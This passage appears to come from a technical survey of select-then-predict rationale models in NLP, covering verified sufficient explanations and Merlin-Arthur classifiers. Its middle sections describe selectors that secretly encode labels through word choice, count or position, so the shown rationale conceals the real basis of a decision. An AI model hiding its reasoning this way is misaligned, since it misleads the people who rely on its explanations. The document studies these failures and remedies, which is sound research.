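Even so, the guarantee can be very useful. Dai and Goebel imagine a model that predicts cancer from a radiology report and selects the hospital's name as its rationale. No doctor would accept that as evidence, but if the predictor received only the name, the doctor knows that the prediction wasn't based on symptoms and can disregard it. The doctor can't learn from the rationale why the selector didn't select the symptoms. Jain and colleagues list this as a limit of FRESH. It also applies to the jointly trained models, because their selectors are neural networks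 that take the full text as input and provide no rationale for their selections.

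## Counterexamples and tests: selected text that conceals the real decision

The selector in a select-then-predict model receives the whole text, and the design doesn't prevent it from predicting the label first and then selecting words whose number or position encodes that label for the predictor. Researchers first described such models as hypothetical examples, but there is now fairly good evidence that ordinary training sometimes produces them.

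### One word for positive, two for negative

The simplest counterexample comes from Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*. It has three parts:

1. An ordinary classifier reads a whole review and labels it positive or negative.
2. The selector keeps the first word of the review if that label is positive, and the first two words if it is negative.
3. The predictor, which has learned to reproduce the first classifier's labels, receives only the kept words.

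Suppose a selector classifies the full review, then passes the predictor one word if the review is positive and two if it is negative. "The film sparkles" becomes "The", and "The film drags" becomes "The film". The predictor only has to count the words, so the model is as accurate as the selector's full-text classifier. The exclusion guarantee still holds, because the predictor never received "sparkles" or "drags", but the selector presumably relied on those words to classify the reviews.

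This limits what a reader can conclude from an odd rationale. In Dai and Goebel's example, a model predicts cancer and gives the hospital's name as its rationale. The selector had access to the symptoms, and it may have picked the name as a code for a diagnosis based on them. The doctor still has no reason to accept the prediction, but can't be sure that the model as a whole ignored the symptoms.

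The support check catches this version because "The film" is not a reason to call a film bad. Zheng and colleagues therefore disguise it with a new selector that keeps the three most positive words if the hidden classifier's label is positive and the three most negative if it is negative. The selector finds them by comparing each word with a prepared list.

Suppose a review praises "charming" leads, "delightful" songs and "gorgeous" sets, but complains of a "dull" plot, "stale" jokes and an "awful" ending. The rationale is "dull", "stale", "awful" if the hidden label is negative, and "charming", "delightful", "gorgeous" if it is positive. The rationale would be the same, and look just as sensible, if the hidden classifier had based the label on the director's name.

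Inspecting the architecture doesn't reveal the hidden classifier either, because a single network can learn to imitate that classifier and the selector together. The model then looks like an ordinary selector followed by an ordinary predictor. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a rationale is no more interpretable than the process that selected it.

### Trojan explanations and dominant selectors

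Jacovi and Goldberg describe two ways in which a rationale can fail like this. In the first, which they call a Trojan explanation, the selected text encodes the label in a form that users wouldn't expect, such as the number of commas or capital letters, or the position of the highlight (the start of the text for one label and the end for the other). In the second, the selector uses a default. If it picks strong praise for positive reviews and nothing in particular for negative ones, the predictor can treat the absence of praise as "negative". This needs little coordination between the selector and the predictor, since a two-label model has to assign a label even to text that contains no evidence.

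With a dominant selector, the selected words support the label in the way a reader would think, but they didn't determine it. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a review whose writer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting and is "only disappointed that it's so short". Their imaginary model wrongly labels the review negative because "Iran" is even more strongly associated with negative reviews in its training data than "disappointed" is. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the label positive. But the selector was trained to imitate the evidence people mark, and people avoid giving a country's name as their reason, so it selects "disappointed". The mistake then looks like an innocent misreading of one word, and the reader can't tell that it came from a prejudice about Iran.

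Some invented numbers show why the predictor would rely on the selector's choice. Suppose 1,000 reviews contain "disappointed" and 600 of them are negative (many of the others say "not disappointed"). Given the word alone, a negative label is 60% likely. Suppose also that the selector identifies the right label from the full text 90% of the time, and keeps "disappointed" only in the reviews it labels negative. It will keep the word in 540 negative reviews and 40 positive ones. A predictor that returns "negative" whenever it receives "disappointed" will be right in 93% of those cases.

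### A definition of encoding

The gap between 60% and 93% is what Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, set out to define. A rationale gives the predictor two things: the selected words, and the fact that the selector chose them. Encoding occurs when the choice carries information about the label beyond what the words carry:

$$P(y \mid x_v = a,\; E_v = 1) \neq P(y \mid x_v = a)$$

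Here $y$ is the label, $v$ is a set of positions in the text and $a$ stands for the words at those positions. $E_v$ is 1 if the selector picks exactly those positions and 0 otherwise. In the example, the left side is 0.93 and the right side is 0.60. Formally, a selector encodes if $y$ and $E_v$ are dependent, given the words $a$, for some set of rationales with positive probability.

The definition doesn't depend on whether a rationale looks sensible. A selector that always keeps the first word doesn't encode, even if its rationales are useless, because a fixed choice carries no information. The selector that keeps "disappointed" does encode, although that word looks like a sensible rationale.

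Encoding can also occur when the selected evidence looks reasonable. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, an image of the heart is the useful evidence. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector could keep whichever image is relevant and drop the troponin result. The predictor can infer that result from which image it receives, but a doctor looking at the rationale sees only the image, without the blood test that made it relevant.

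### Evidence that trained models do this

Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether the model's decision can be predicted from the mask, the ones and zeros that mark each token as selected or not. They trained a second classifier to predict the decision from the mask alone, without the words. The table gives its accuracy in per cent. A dash means there is no result because they couldn't get the training to converge.

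| Task | Chance | Lei and colleagues' design | Bastings and colleagues' design | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences (SST-2) | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| Topic of news items | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| Findings of clinical trials | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |

Most of these results are above chance. The masks from FRESH, which trains its two parts separately, usually reveal less, but on the clinical trials they reveal more than those from Lei and colleagues' design.

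In a similar experiment, the second classifier received the length of the selected text and counts of features such as commas, dashes and capital letters. For news topics, it predicted the decision 41.4% of the time using counts from the full text, and between 43.3% and 47.7% of the time using counts from the rationales. So selection made these surface features slightly more informative.

These experiments show that a code is possible, but not that any predictor used one. A selector that simply picks out evidence, without encoding a decision, can also produce masks that predict the label. For example, if people tend to put praise at the start of a review and complaints at the end, the position of the evidence will predict the label even if the predictor uses only the words. The mask also reveals the length of the text, which may vary with the label. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude only that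 there is no guarantee that a predictor won't use the signal.

Holvoet's (2025) master's thesis, *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, comes closer to showing actual use. Holvoet chose a task in which one part of the input is indispensable. In the fact-checking dataset FEVER, each input is a claim followed by a document, and the label is whether the document supports or refutes the claim. A classifier given only the documents labels 56% of the test set correctly, compared with 92% for one given both the claims and the documents.

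Holvoet then trained select-then-predict models with a penalty for selecting any word of the claim. The best ones selected none of it, so their predictors received none of the claim, yet they still got 80% right when they kept a tenth of the text and 78% when they kept a fifth. The documents alone can't explain results that far above 56%, so the choice of words must have conveyed most of the missing information.

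The thesis also reports that an ordinary full-text classifier got only 49% right on the same selections. That comparison adds less than it seems to, since any classifier given neither the claim nor the code should score about that low.

The penalty forced these models to find a way around the claim, but the models trained without it gave a more worrying result. They selected anywhere from 2% to 94% of the claim, depending on the random starting point. Some that selected only 2% to 4% still had a test accuracy of 75% to 77%, so they seem to have learned a code without being pushed towards one. The best-performing models selected most of the claim, and a full-text classifier could use their rationales almost as well as their own predictors could. Encoding can therefore happen in training but often doesn't, at least on this task.

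### Changing a word without changing the meaning

A hidden decision would be less of a problem if readers could learn how a selector behaves. Zheng and colleagues tested this with small changes of wording. They trained the designs of Lei and colleagues and of Bastings and colleagues to sort single sentences into five grades of sentiment. Then they replaced one noun, verb or adjective at a time, such as "use" with "usage". They used BERT to find words that fitted the sentence and a dictionary of synonyms to remove those with a different meaning. People checked 100 of these changes and judged that 91 kept the same sentiment, and that the old rationale was still adequate for all 91.

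They counted only the changes that left the model's prediction the same, since there is then no obvious reason for the rationale to change. The rationale still changed in 33.5% of these cases for Bastings and colleagues' design and 22.6% for Lei and colleagues', usually with only one word added or removed.

The two designs differed in where the selection changed. With Lei and colleagues' design, 78% of the changes were at the replaced word itself, possibly because the new word was slightly less informative than the old one. With the other, more accurate design, only 30% were at the replaced word. Most of its changes were at words that had not been replaced, often five or more positions away.

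Zheng and colleagues then showed ten of a model's real selections to graduate students who knew machine learning. The students had to match rationales to the original and altered versions of 20 further sentences, and they got 45 of 80 pairs right. Guessing would get 40 right on average, and 45 or more about one time in six, so the result is little evidence that the students understood the selector. However, a study this small could have missed a modest degree of understanding, and the students had only ten examples to learn from.

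None of this is direct evidence of encoding, because a selector with no hidden message could also be inconsistent about borderline words. But the instability does make a code harder to notice, because a reader who sees an odd word enter the rationale has no stable pattern to compare it with.

### How training can lead there

One cause is the penalty for length, which is supposed to make rationales readable. Jethani and colleagues prove that in models that train the selector and predictor together, the selector keeps at most one input position at the optimum. The proof assumes that the input fully determines the label, that there are no more labels than input positions, and that the penalty grows with the number of selected positions.

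The proof constructs the code. The selector classifies the input and selects text at the position assigned to its label, and the predictor learns which position stands for which label. This gives perfect accuracy with very little selected text. A real phrase can't be more accurate and is longer, so the length penalty favours the code. The predictor must be able to see the position, which it can if the dropped words leave blanks.

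A method called L2X came very close to this on images of handwritten digits. It selected a single pixel from each image and identified the digit with 96.0% accuracy. When Jethani and colleagues gave the same pixels to a predictor that had not been trained with L2X's selector, accuracy fell to 11.4%, about chance for ten digits. Training may not reach the optimum that the theorems describe, and two other jointly trained methods in the same experiment kept more pixels and fell only to 50.3% and 56.9%.

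A code can also grow from an accident. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, show how a pattern with no connection to the label can acquire one through selection. Suppose 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews all contain both a full stop and a comma. Neither mark is any use for predicting the label. Early in training, the selector happens to keep the full stop in 60% of the positive reviews and 40% of the negative ones, and the comma in the rest. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a review is positive when its rationale is a full stop:

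$$P(\text{positive} \mid \text{full stop selected}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.5}{0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5} = 0.6$$

The predictor now does better than chance by taking a full stop as a sign of a positive review. This lowers the loss whenever the selector keeps full stops in positive reviews, so training makes the selector do so more often. If the shares reach 90% and 10%, predicting "positive" from a full stop is right 90% of the time, even though a full stop in the original data still carries no information. Researchers call this degeneration. In a real example that Liu and colleagues say they cherry-picked, the whole rationale for a positive rating of a beer's appearance is a single full stop.

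To support the argument, the researchers trained a selector to keep about 10% of each review, with no reward for accuracy, and trained a predictor on these more or less random fragments to classify comments on a beer's aroma. The predictor was right about 95% of the time on the training reviews, close to a classifier given the full text. A predictor trained on full texts was right only about 58% of the time on the same training fragments, so the fragments seem to contain little real sentiment. The first predictor's high accuracy did not carry over to the validation reviews, which it had not trained on.

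That last result means the 95% is mostly memorisation. If the fragments are truly random, no pattern in them can predict a new review's label better than the sentiment they happen to contain. So the experiment shows how easily a predictor fits meaningless patterns, but it doesn't show a selector creating a correlation that holds on new reviews. The 58% may also be somewhat low, because the full-text predictor wasn't trained on fragments. Still, a selector in joint training gets its feedback from just such a predictor, and if the predictor does well on any text it is given, that feedback does little to steer the selector towards the real evidence.

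### Getting stuck on the wrong sentence

Joint training can also settle on a poor rationale without any code. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call this interlocking in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*. Their toy example is a text of two sentences, A and B, where A is the better evidence. The table gives example losses for each combination, where lower is better.

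| | Predictor has trained on A | Predictor has trained on B |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks A | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks B | 20 | 2 |

If the selector starts by picking B, the predictor learns to use B and the loss is 2. Switching to A would lower the loss to 1, but only if both switched. The loss rises to 10 if only the selector switches, because the predictor hasn't been trained on A, and to 20 if only the predictor switches.

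The paper proves that the training objective itself causes this problem. For any fixed predictor, the expected loss is a straight-line function of the probability of picking A. Joint training looks for the best predictor at each probability, so its loss curve follows the lowest of many straight lines. Such a curve bends downwards like a hill, so either end can be a local minimum, including the end where B is always picked.

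Yu and colleagues' 2021 experiments show that accuracy is a poor guide to whether the selected text conceals the real decision. They added a comma or a full stop to the start of each beer review, and the choice of mark matched the aroma label 80% of the time. The first sentence is usually about the beer's appearance and contains the human-marked evidence on aroma in only 0.5% of test reviews, but Lei and colleagues' design selected that sentence 99.9% of the time. The selected text's overlap with the human-marked evidence was an F1 of 3.4 out of 100, compared with 65.9 on the unaltered reviews. Accuracy fell only from 84.2% to 83.3%.

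A rationale like that is bad evidence, but it isn't necessarily misleading. The predictor relies on the first sentence, and a reader who sees an aroma rating explained by a remark about colour can largely see what went wrong. With degeneration or a dominant selector, the rationale misleads the reader about how the prediction was made. The two problems get confused in practice because researchers usually measure both by overlap with human-marked evidence, which drops in either case.

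### Remedies and their limits

As an early remedy, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, added an adversary that is trained to predict the label from the text the selector leaves out, and trained the selector to leave nothing that helps this prediction. This rules out "The film" as a complete rationale, because "drags" would remain in the leftover text. They also had the selector predict the label itself and use that prediction in choosing the rationale.

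Zheng and colleagues point out that including all the relevant words in the rationale doesn't rule out a code between the selector and the predictor. The selector can keep those words plus the opening one or two, and the predictor can ignore everything except the opening. The longer rationale makes the code harder to spot because it contains the evidence a reader would look for.

Puli and colleagues give a small example, with the same structure as the troponin case, in which the unselected inputs are useless for predicting the label and the selector still encodes. The inputs are three fair coin tosses, $a$, $b$ and $c$. If $c$ is heads, the label copies $a$ with probability 0.9, and if $c$ is tails, it copies $b$ with probability 0.9. The selector keeps $a$ when $c$ is heads and $b$ when $c$ is tails. This leaves $c$ and the irrelevant coin, which together don't help predict the label. But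 if $a$ is heads, the probability that the label is heads is 0.7 overall and 0.9 when the selector has kept $a$. The difference comes from $c$, which never appears in the rationale.

Another fix for degeneration is to have the selector and predictor share an encoder, the part of the network that turns words into vectors. Liu and colleagues rate this as the strongest of the earlier fixes, but their results are mixed. With about 20% of each beer review selected, a shared encoder raised the overlap with human-marked evidence from 49.8 to 69.4 for aroma but lowered it from 58.8 to 51.7 for palate.

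The shared encoder also does worse with pretrained networks. Yuan and colleagues found that its overlap with human-marked words for aroma fell from 50.2 with a small recurrent network to 39.5 with BERT. They also counted outright failures of Lei and colleagues' original design with BERT. A review counted as a failure if the prediction was right but the rationale had at most a fifth of the human-marked words and at least half of it was punctuation and words such as "the" and "of". They found such failures in 12.4% of test reviews. A shared encoder also doesn't prevent the selector from using a code, and better overlap with human evidence wouldn't rule one out, because the disguised selector with its three negative words would achieve that too.

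Liu and colleagues target the code directly with an attacker, a second selector that picks text from a review to make the predictor return the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker only has to select a full stop from a negative review. Training then pushes the predictor to answer 50–50 on whatever the attacker selects. Once the predictor no longer treats full stops as a signal, training no longer rewards the original selector for choosing them.

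The obvious worry is that the attacker will pick real evidence. Many negative reviews contain some praise, and the predictor shouldn't learn to treat praise as neutral. Liu and colleagues answer this with an assumption and a short calculation. Let $P_1$ be the share of positive reviews that contain a given piece of praise, and $P_2$ the share of negative reviews that contain it. If the attacker finds it in every negative review where it occurs, the predictor's confidence that praise means "positive" settles at

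$$1 - \frac{P_2}{2P_1 + 2P_2}$$

If praise is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, this value is never below 0.75. With shares of 0.9 and 0.3, it is 0.875. The predictor can therefore still use real evidence, but with somewhat less confidence.

With the original design, training the predictor against the attacker improved overlap with human-marked evidence in all nine beer-review settings, by up to 9 points. The attacker fooled ordinary predictors very often, but fooled predictors trained against it only about half the time. A high success rate doesn't prove there is a code, though, because an attacker could also flip the label by selecting a sincere complaint about the taste from a review that praises the look. A disguised selector can also survive this training for the same reason real evidence does. Negative words are more common in negative reviews, so the predictor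 may keep trusting them, whatever the selector actually based the label on.

A predictor can't learn a selector's code if it never trains on that selector's choices. REAL-X, a method from Jethani and colleagues, therefore trains the predictor on random selections that each keep about half of the input. On the digits, its own predictor was 93.8% accurate, and an independent predictor given its selections was still 86.7% accurate. In artificial data with a hidden switch like the troponin result, REAL-X selected the switch every time, whereas jointly trained methods selected it between 24% and 62% of the time. Holvoet tried something similar by penalising the predictor for departing from what a fixed full-text classifier returns on the same rationale. The penalty nearly closed the gap between the predictor and the classifier when the model kept a fifth of the text. When the model kept a tenth,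 however, the best one with the penalty had a wider gap than the best one without it.

EVAL-X, the independent predictor that Jethani and colleagues use for testing, also trains on random selections. It exposes the one-pixel code. Puli and colleagues prove that a selection with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes, but reaching that score can take a long selection, and rationales have to be short. In the coin example with a limit of one coin, the selector that encodes scores best, even though it hides the switch. Its average log-probability is about −0.44, where higher is better, compared with −0.61 for always selecting $a$ and −0.69 for always selecting $c$, which doesn't encode.

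*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) demonstrates the weakness on film reviews. One of its methods selects tokens by how strongly they are associated with the predicted label, using nothing from the model except that label. With only ten tokens per review, EVAL-X accuracy reached 83.7%, above the cut-off for detecting a code. The method therefore passes the test, even though it is more or less the disguised selector from the counterexample.

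Puli and colleagues propose a replacement, STRIPE-X, which measures how much the selector's choice reveals about the label once the words are known. This measure is zero only if there is no encoding, and they prove that STRIPE-X ranks every selector that doesn't encode above every one that does. They used it to find encoding in a language model's explanations of film-review sentiment.

Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to change the order of the steps. In their scheme, predict-select-verify, the predictor first labels the full text. The selector then searches for a span that gets the same label from the same predictor, and the model shows the span only if it does. The selector can't affect the decision, which has already been made, and accuracy doesn't suffer, because the predictor uses the whole text. Since the predictor must also label fragments, Jacovi and Goldberg fine-tune it on randomly highlighted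 texts as well as full ones.

The reader learns only that the span is enough to produce the label. The rest of the text may have mattered as well or more, and Jacovi and Goldberg don't claim otherwise. Many different spans will usually pass, so somebody has to decide which one to show. Some of them may pass for poor reasons. For example, if a predictor returns "negative" for any text without praise, the word "the" will pass as evidence for every negative review.

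The review of the film about Iran would also pass verification. The predictor labels the full text negative because of "Iran", then labels "disappointed" negative on its own. To find the prejudice, a developer would still have to change "Iran" to "Hawaii" and run the model again.

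## Mathematical proofs about selected text

In Jacovi and Goldberg's predict-select-verify scheme, a span passes if the model gives it the same label as the full text, which tests only one altered text. A stricter standard requires a proof that the label stays the same across a stated set of texts that share the selected words and differ only in the others. Such a set is usually far too large to test one text at a time, so researchers use programs called verifiers, which work with whole ranges of inputs at once.

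Let $x$ be the text, $S$ the selected positions and $B_S(x)$ the set of allowed texts, all of which agree with $x$ at those positions. The selected words are a sufficient explanation for a model $M$ if

$$M(x') = M(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \in B_S(x)$$

The full text always meets this condition, because it leaves no words to change. Researchers therefore look for a minimal sufficient explanation, which would no longer be sufficient if it lost any one of its words. The words don't have to be next to each other.

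### Dropping one word at a time

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard algorithm. It starts with every word in the explanation and goes through them in some order. For each word, it uses a verifier to check whether the label would still hold if that word and all those already removed could change. If so, the algorithm removes the word from the explanation. Otherwise, it keeps the word permanently.

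Suppose a classifier adds up one score per word and labels a review positive if the total is above zero. The review "warm, funny and brilliantly acted" has a total of 6, and each word has a short list of allowed replacements.

| Word | Score | Lowest score on its list | Worst total if freed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| warm | 1 | −1 | 4 | freed |
| funny | 2 | −1 | 1 | freed |
| and | 0 | 0 | 1 | freed |
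| brilliantly | 3 | −2 | −4 | kept |
| acted | 0 | 0 | 1 | freed |

The explanation is "brilliantly". One pass is enough because freeing more words never raises the worst total, so a word that has to be kept at one step would also have to be kept at any later step.

The algorithm gives a different explanation if it goes from right to left. It frees "acted" and then "brilliantly", which brings the worst total down to 1. It then can't free "funny" or "warm", so those two words are the explanation. Both explanations are minimal, and they have no words in common. A proof that "warm" and "funny" are enough therefore doesn't show that the classifier ignored "brilliantly", which has the highest score in the review, or that "warm" and "funny" were necessary for the label. If both changed to their worst replacements and the rest stayed the same, the review would still be classified as positive.

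The verifier for this classifier only has to add, but a verifier for a neural network has to follow ranges of numbers through many layers. Bassan and colleagues work through a toy network in which two inputs are fixed at 1 and a third can be anything from 0 to 1. One neuron multiplies the free input by 2 and the fixed inputs by 2 and 1, so the total is between 3 and 5. Carrying such ranges through to the output gives the predicted class a score between 46 and 55 and the other class a score between 15 and 22. These ranges don't overlap, so no allowed value of the free input can change the label.

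Overlapping ranges would not have proved the opposite, because the calculated ranges can be wider than what the network can produce. When they overlap, the verifier has to split the problem into cases, for instance by whether a neuron is on or off. At worst, the number of cases doubles with every neuron.

### Optimal robust explanations for text

La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to sentiment classifiers in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*. A network receives each word as an embedding, a vector of numbers, and they let a free word's vector change only within a limited region around its original value. Without this limit, some vector would nearly always flip the label, and the only sufficient explanation would be the whole text. Even a small region can have this effect. When the free words' vectors could move by a distance of 0.1, the smallest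 explanation for the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings" was the whole review.

In most of the experiments, the region is a box. Each word's box is the smallest one that contains the vectors of its $k$ nearest words. A box suits the verifier because it is a range for each number in the vector. It also covers every combination of neighbours, which comes to about 577 billion texts when ten words are free and each has 15 neighbours.

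An optimal robust explanation is guaranteed to keep the label the same for every point in the boxes, and to do so with the lowest total penalty of any set of words. The user sets the penalty for each word, and if all penalties are equal, the explanation has the fewest words possible. Optimality is stricter than minimality. In the toy review, "warm, funny" is minimal but not optimal, because "brilliantly" is enough on its own.

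One of their two algorithms finds the optimal explanation by collecting counterexamples, which are allowed changes that flip the label. In the toy review, changing "warm" and "brilliantly" to their worst replacements flips the label, and so does changing "funny" and "brilliantly". Any sufficient explanation must therefore keep at least one word from each pair fixed. The smallest set that does this is "brilliantly" alone, so the algorithm passes it to the verifier as a candidate. If the verifier finds no other counterexample, the candidate is optimal. If it finds one, the algorithm adds it to the collection and proposes a new candidate.

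The same method can be used to test for prejudice. The user names words that shouldn't matter and requires the explanation to leave them out. La Malfa and colleagues prove that no such explanation exists if and only if some allowed change to those words alone flips the label. Jacovi and Goldberg's model, which called a review negative because of the word "Iran", would fail this test if "Hawaii" were in the box around "Iran", but could pass if it weren't. In one of La Malfa and colleagues' real examples of a biased decision, the boxes covered 27 neighbours per word, and in another they covered 375, which must include some rather distant words.

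An explanation can be provably sufficient for a prediction and still be a bad reason for it. One of La Malfa and colleagues' networks labelled "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" negative, an error they attribute to the model's use of "not" as a negative word. The optimal explanation for this prediction passes a strict test of sufficiency but fails the support check. It is still useful to a developer because it shows which words are enough to guarantee the wrong label.

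The proofs also show how much sampling can miss. Anchors, a popular method, looks for words that keep the label the same in nearly all of a sample of altered texts. On film-review sentences, its explanations for one type of network kept the label 99.6% of the time on average, but only 12.5% of them were robust throughout the boxes. For a second type of network, the average was 99.5%, but none of the explanations were robust. La Malfa and colleagues point out that Anchors was never designed to guarantee such robustness. The comparison is also a bit harsh because a box contains many vectors that belong to no word, so some of the failures may happen at inputs that don't correspond to any actual text.

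The boxes are both too broad and too narrow to represent realistic changes to a text. They include vectors that match no real word, which can make explanations longer than they need to be. They also leave out deletions, changes of word order and replacements by words with distant vectors. Readers need to know the size of the boxes to judge how much a guaranteed label means.

The networks were tiny, with at most six layers and 20,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and they represented each word by five numbers. The longest texts had 100 words. The faster algorithm took about 8 seconds with regions of radius 0.01 and about 42 minutes with a radius of 0.1, and the spread in the second figure was almost as large as the figure. On one tweet, one algorithm took 25 minutes and the other less than half a second.

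### How far verification has come

Newer work handles much larger networks, but almost entirely on images. The method in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* merges neurons that behave alike into a smaller network, whose output is a range that always contains the original network's output. A proof of sufficiency on the smaller network therefore also holds for the original. If the proof fails, the selection may still be sufficient for the original network, so the method splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. The method cut computing time by 36% to 56% on three image datasets.

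Its one test on language used a set of medical safety texts, the only language data in the annual competition for neural network verifiers. On average, the method took 0.66 seconds, compared with 0.71 without the merging, and the explanations had 6.7 features. The experiment changes an embedding of the input, so these features seem to be coordinates of a vector, not words in the text. If so, the result is a proof about a language classifier but not about an extractive rationale.

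*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) covers the largest network with detailed results, an image classifier with 17.2 million parameters and about 230,000 non-linear activations (the on-off units that require the verifier to split cases). At that size, the verifier often runs out of time before it reaches an answer about a pixel, and the standard algorithm then keeps that pixel in the explanation. The explanation is still sufficient, because the prediction still holds when an extra pixel is fixed, but it may be far from minimal.

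On handwritten digits, the standard algorithm took about four hours per image and kept 452 of 784 pixels on average. It found no counterexamples, so it didn't prove that any of the 452 was needed. De Palma and colleagues instead put the undecided pixels in a separate group and let them vary in later queries. Their method took about 74 minutes per image and kept 457 pixels, of which 207 had a counterexample and 249 remained undecided. On small colour photographs, the standard algorithm took more than seven hours per image. Each of these averages comes from only three images.

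*FAME* (2026) reports the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a common design for image networks, on the same photographs. It does this by relaxing the requirement that explanations be minimal. They are still provably sufficient, but they are minimal only relative to a simplified calculation. A separate procedure measures how far they might be from truly minimal ones.

None of these studies proves anything about which words determine the prediction of a model the size of the standard BERT (about 110 million parameters, small by current standards), let alone one of today's chatbots. A lack of computing power is only part of the obstacle. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) proves that finding the smallest sufficient explanation is NP-complete (no known method is fast in every case) for a standard type of network, even if every word outside the explanation is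 replaced with one fixed filler. If the label must hold for a whole region of changes, the problem is harder still, and so is getting reasonably close to the smallest size. These results concern the worst case, so an individual text may be easy.

### Training a model to output the words

Bassan, Eliav and Gur avoid the search with sufficient subset training, which trains a network to produce the explanation together with the label. The network has one output for the label and another that scores each token between 0 and 1. Tokens that score at least 0.5 form the explanation. Unlike the predictor in a select-then-predict model, this network uses the full text to predict the label.

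During training, each text goes through the network twice. On the second pass, the selected tokens stay as they are and something else replaces the others. The program then lowers a combined loss:

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi L_{\text{card}}$$

The first term penalises wrong labels, the second penalises a difference between the labels from the first and second passes, and the third penalises long selections. The weights $\lambda$ and $\xi$ balance the terms. In the experiments on text, the replacement was either BERT's mask token, which stands for a missing word, or random tokens. The researchers also trained with deliberately harmful changes within a region, the kind a verifier checks, but only on images.

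They tested BERT on film reviews (IMDB) and on sentence pairs (SNLI), where the task is to say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The table compares their models with SIS, a post hoc method that searches for sufficient words in an ordinary classifier. The last column shows the share of test texts whose label did not change after the replacement.

| Data | Method | Replacement | Share of text selected | Same label |
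|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | SIS | mask | 22.6% | 97.9% |
| Film reviews | Trained model | mask | 29.0% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews | Trained model | random | 49.7% | 95.7% |
| Sentence pairs | SIS | mask | 12.7% | 49.3% |
| Sentence pairs | Trained model | mask | 39.0% | 95.9% |
| Sentence pairs | Trained model | random | 53.7% | 95.4% |

On film reviews with the mask token, the trained model is hardly better than SIS and selects more text. Its advantage there is speed, since it takes about a millisecond per review and SIS takes 15 seconds. On sentence pairs it is far more reliable, though it selects three times as much text. The extra training lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in every case.

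These percentages are measurements over a test set, not proofs. A score of 98.1% means that for about one review in 50, the selected words don't preserve the label, and the network's output doesn't show which ones. With the mask token, there is only one altered text to try, so a user can check a review by running the network once more. That check covers only the masked text. With random tokens, the user can only try a sample of the possible replacements, as with Anchors. The selection is also rather long for a reader, at about half of each film review.

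### A helpful selector and a deceptive one

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) gives a different kind of proof, which bounds how much the selected features reveal about the correct label on average, not for an individual text. Arthur is a classifier that receives only selected features. Merlin selects features to make Arthur return the correct class, and Morgana selects them to make it return a wrong one. Arthur has no information about which of them made the selection, and it may answer "Don't know". The names come from a protocol in the theory of computation.

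Morgana's purpose is to prevent selectors from encoding the label. Suppose pictures of boats and of islands contain sea and sky equally often, and Merlin selects the sea for boats and the sky for islands. Morgana can then select the sky from a picture of a boat, and Arthur will misclassify it as an island. Training pushes Arthur to answer "Don't know" when shown either feature, so Merlin has to select something that distinguishes boats from islands. Liu and colleagues' attacker works much like Morgana, but Wäldchen and colleagues add a theorem and the option to abstain.

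The theorem uses two error rates that anyone can measure on a test set:

- Completeness: in each class, Arthur is right about Merlin's selections with probability at least $1 - \epsilon_c$.
- Soundness: in each class, Morgana gets Arthur to return the wrong class with probability at most $\epsilon_s$.

The quantity they bound is precision. Take a text, note what Merlin selects from it, and pick another text at random that contains the same feature. Precision is the probability that the second text has the same correct label as the first. For two classes,

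$$\text{precision} \geq 1 - \epsilon_c - \frac{(\kappa/\alpha)\,\epsilon_s}{1 - \epsilon_c + (\kappa/\alpha)\,\epsilon_s / B}$$

Here $B$ is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller one, and $\alpha$ is Morgana's success rate relative to Merlin's at finding features that convince Arthur. The remaining term, $\kappa$, describes asymmetric feature correlation, a quirk of some datasets.

Suppose the two classes are equally common, Merlin fails 5% of the time, and Morgana succeeds 2% of the time. A feature that carries no information has a precision of 0.5, and the label carries one bit of information.

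| $\kappa/\alpha$ | Precision is at least | Information about the label is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.63 bits |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.23 bits |
| 50 | 0.44 | no guarantee |

The measured error rates are the same in all three rows. In the last one, the theorem allows every selected feature to be worthless.

Even the first row is about averages. Another result in the paper implies that if average precision is 0.93, Merlin's selection has a precision above 0.8 for at least 65% of texts. A reader with one text and one selected feature can't tell from the theorem whether that text is one of these.

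### Fish, fruit and the size of κ

Wäldchen and colleagues explain $\kappa$ with a set of 14 pictures. The first class has six pictures that each show a different fish, and one picture of six different fruits. The second class has six pictures that each show one fruit, and one picture of all six fish. Merlin selects a fish in the first class and a fruit in the second, and Arthur accepts any fish as proof of the first class and any fruit as proof of the second. This strategy works for 12 of the 14 pictures, and Morgana can exploit it only in the other two.

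But each fish appears exactly once in each class, so a single fish has a precision of 0.5 and doesn't help predict the class. The error rates are low because the misleading features are spread over six pictures in one class but all appear in a single picture in the other. With $\kappa = 6$, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.36, which is correct but useless.

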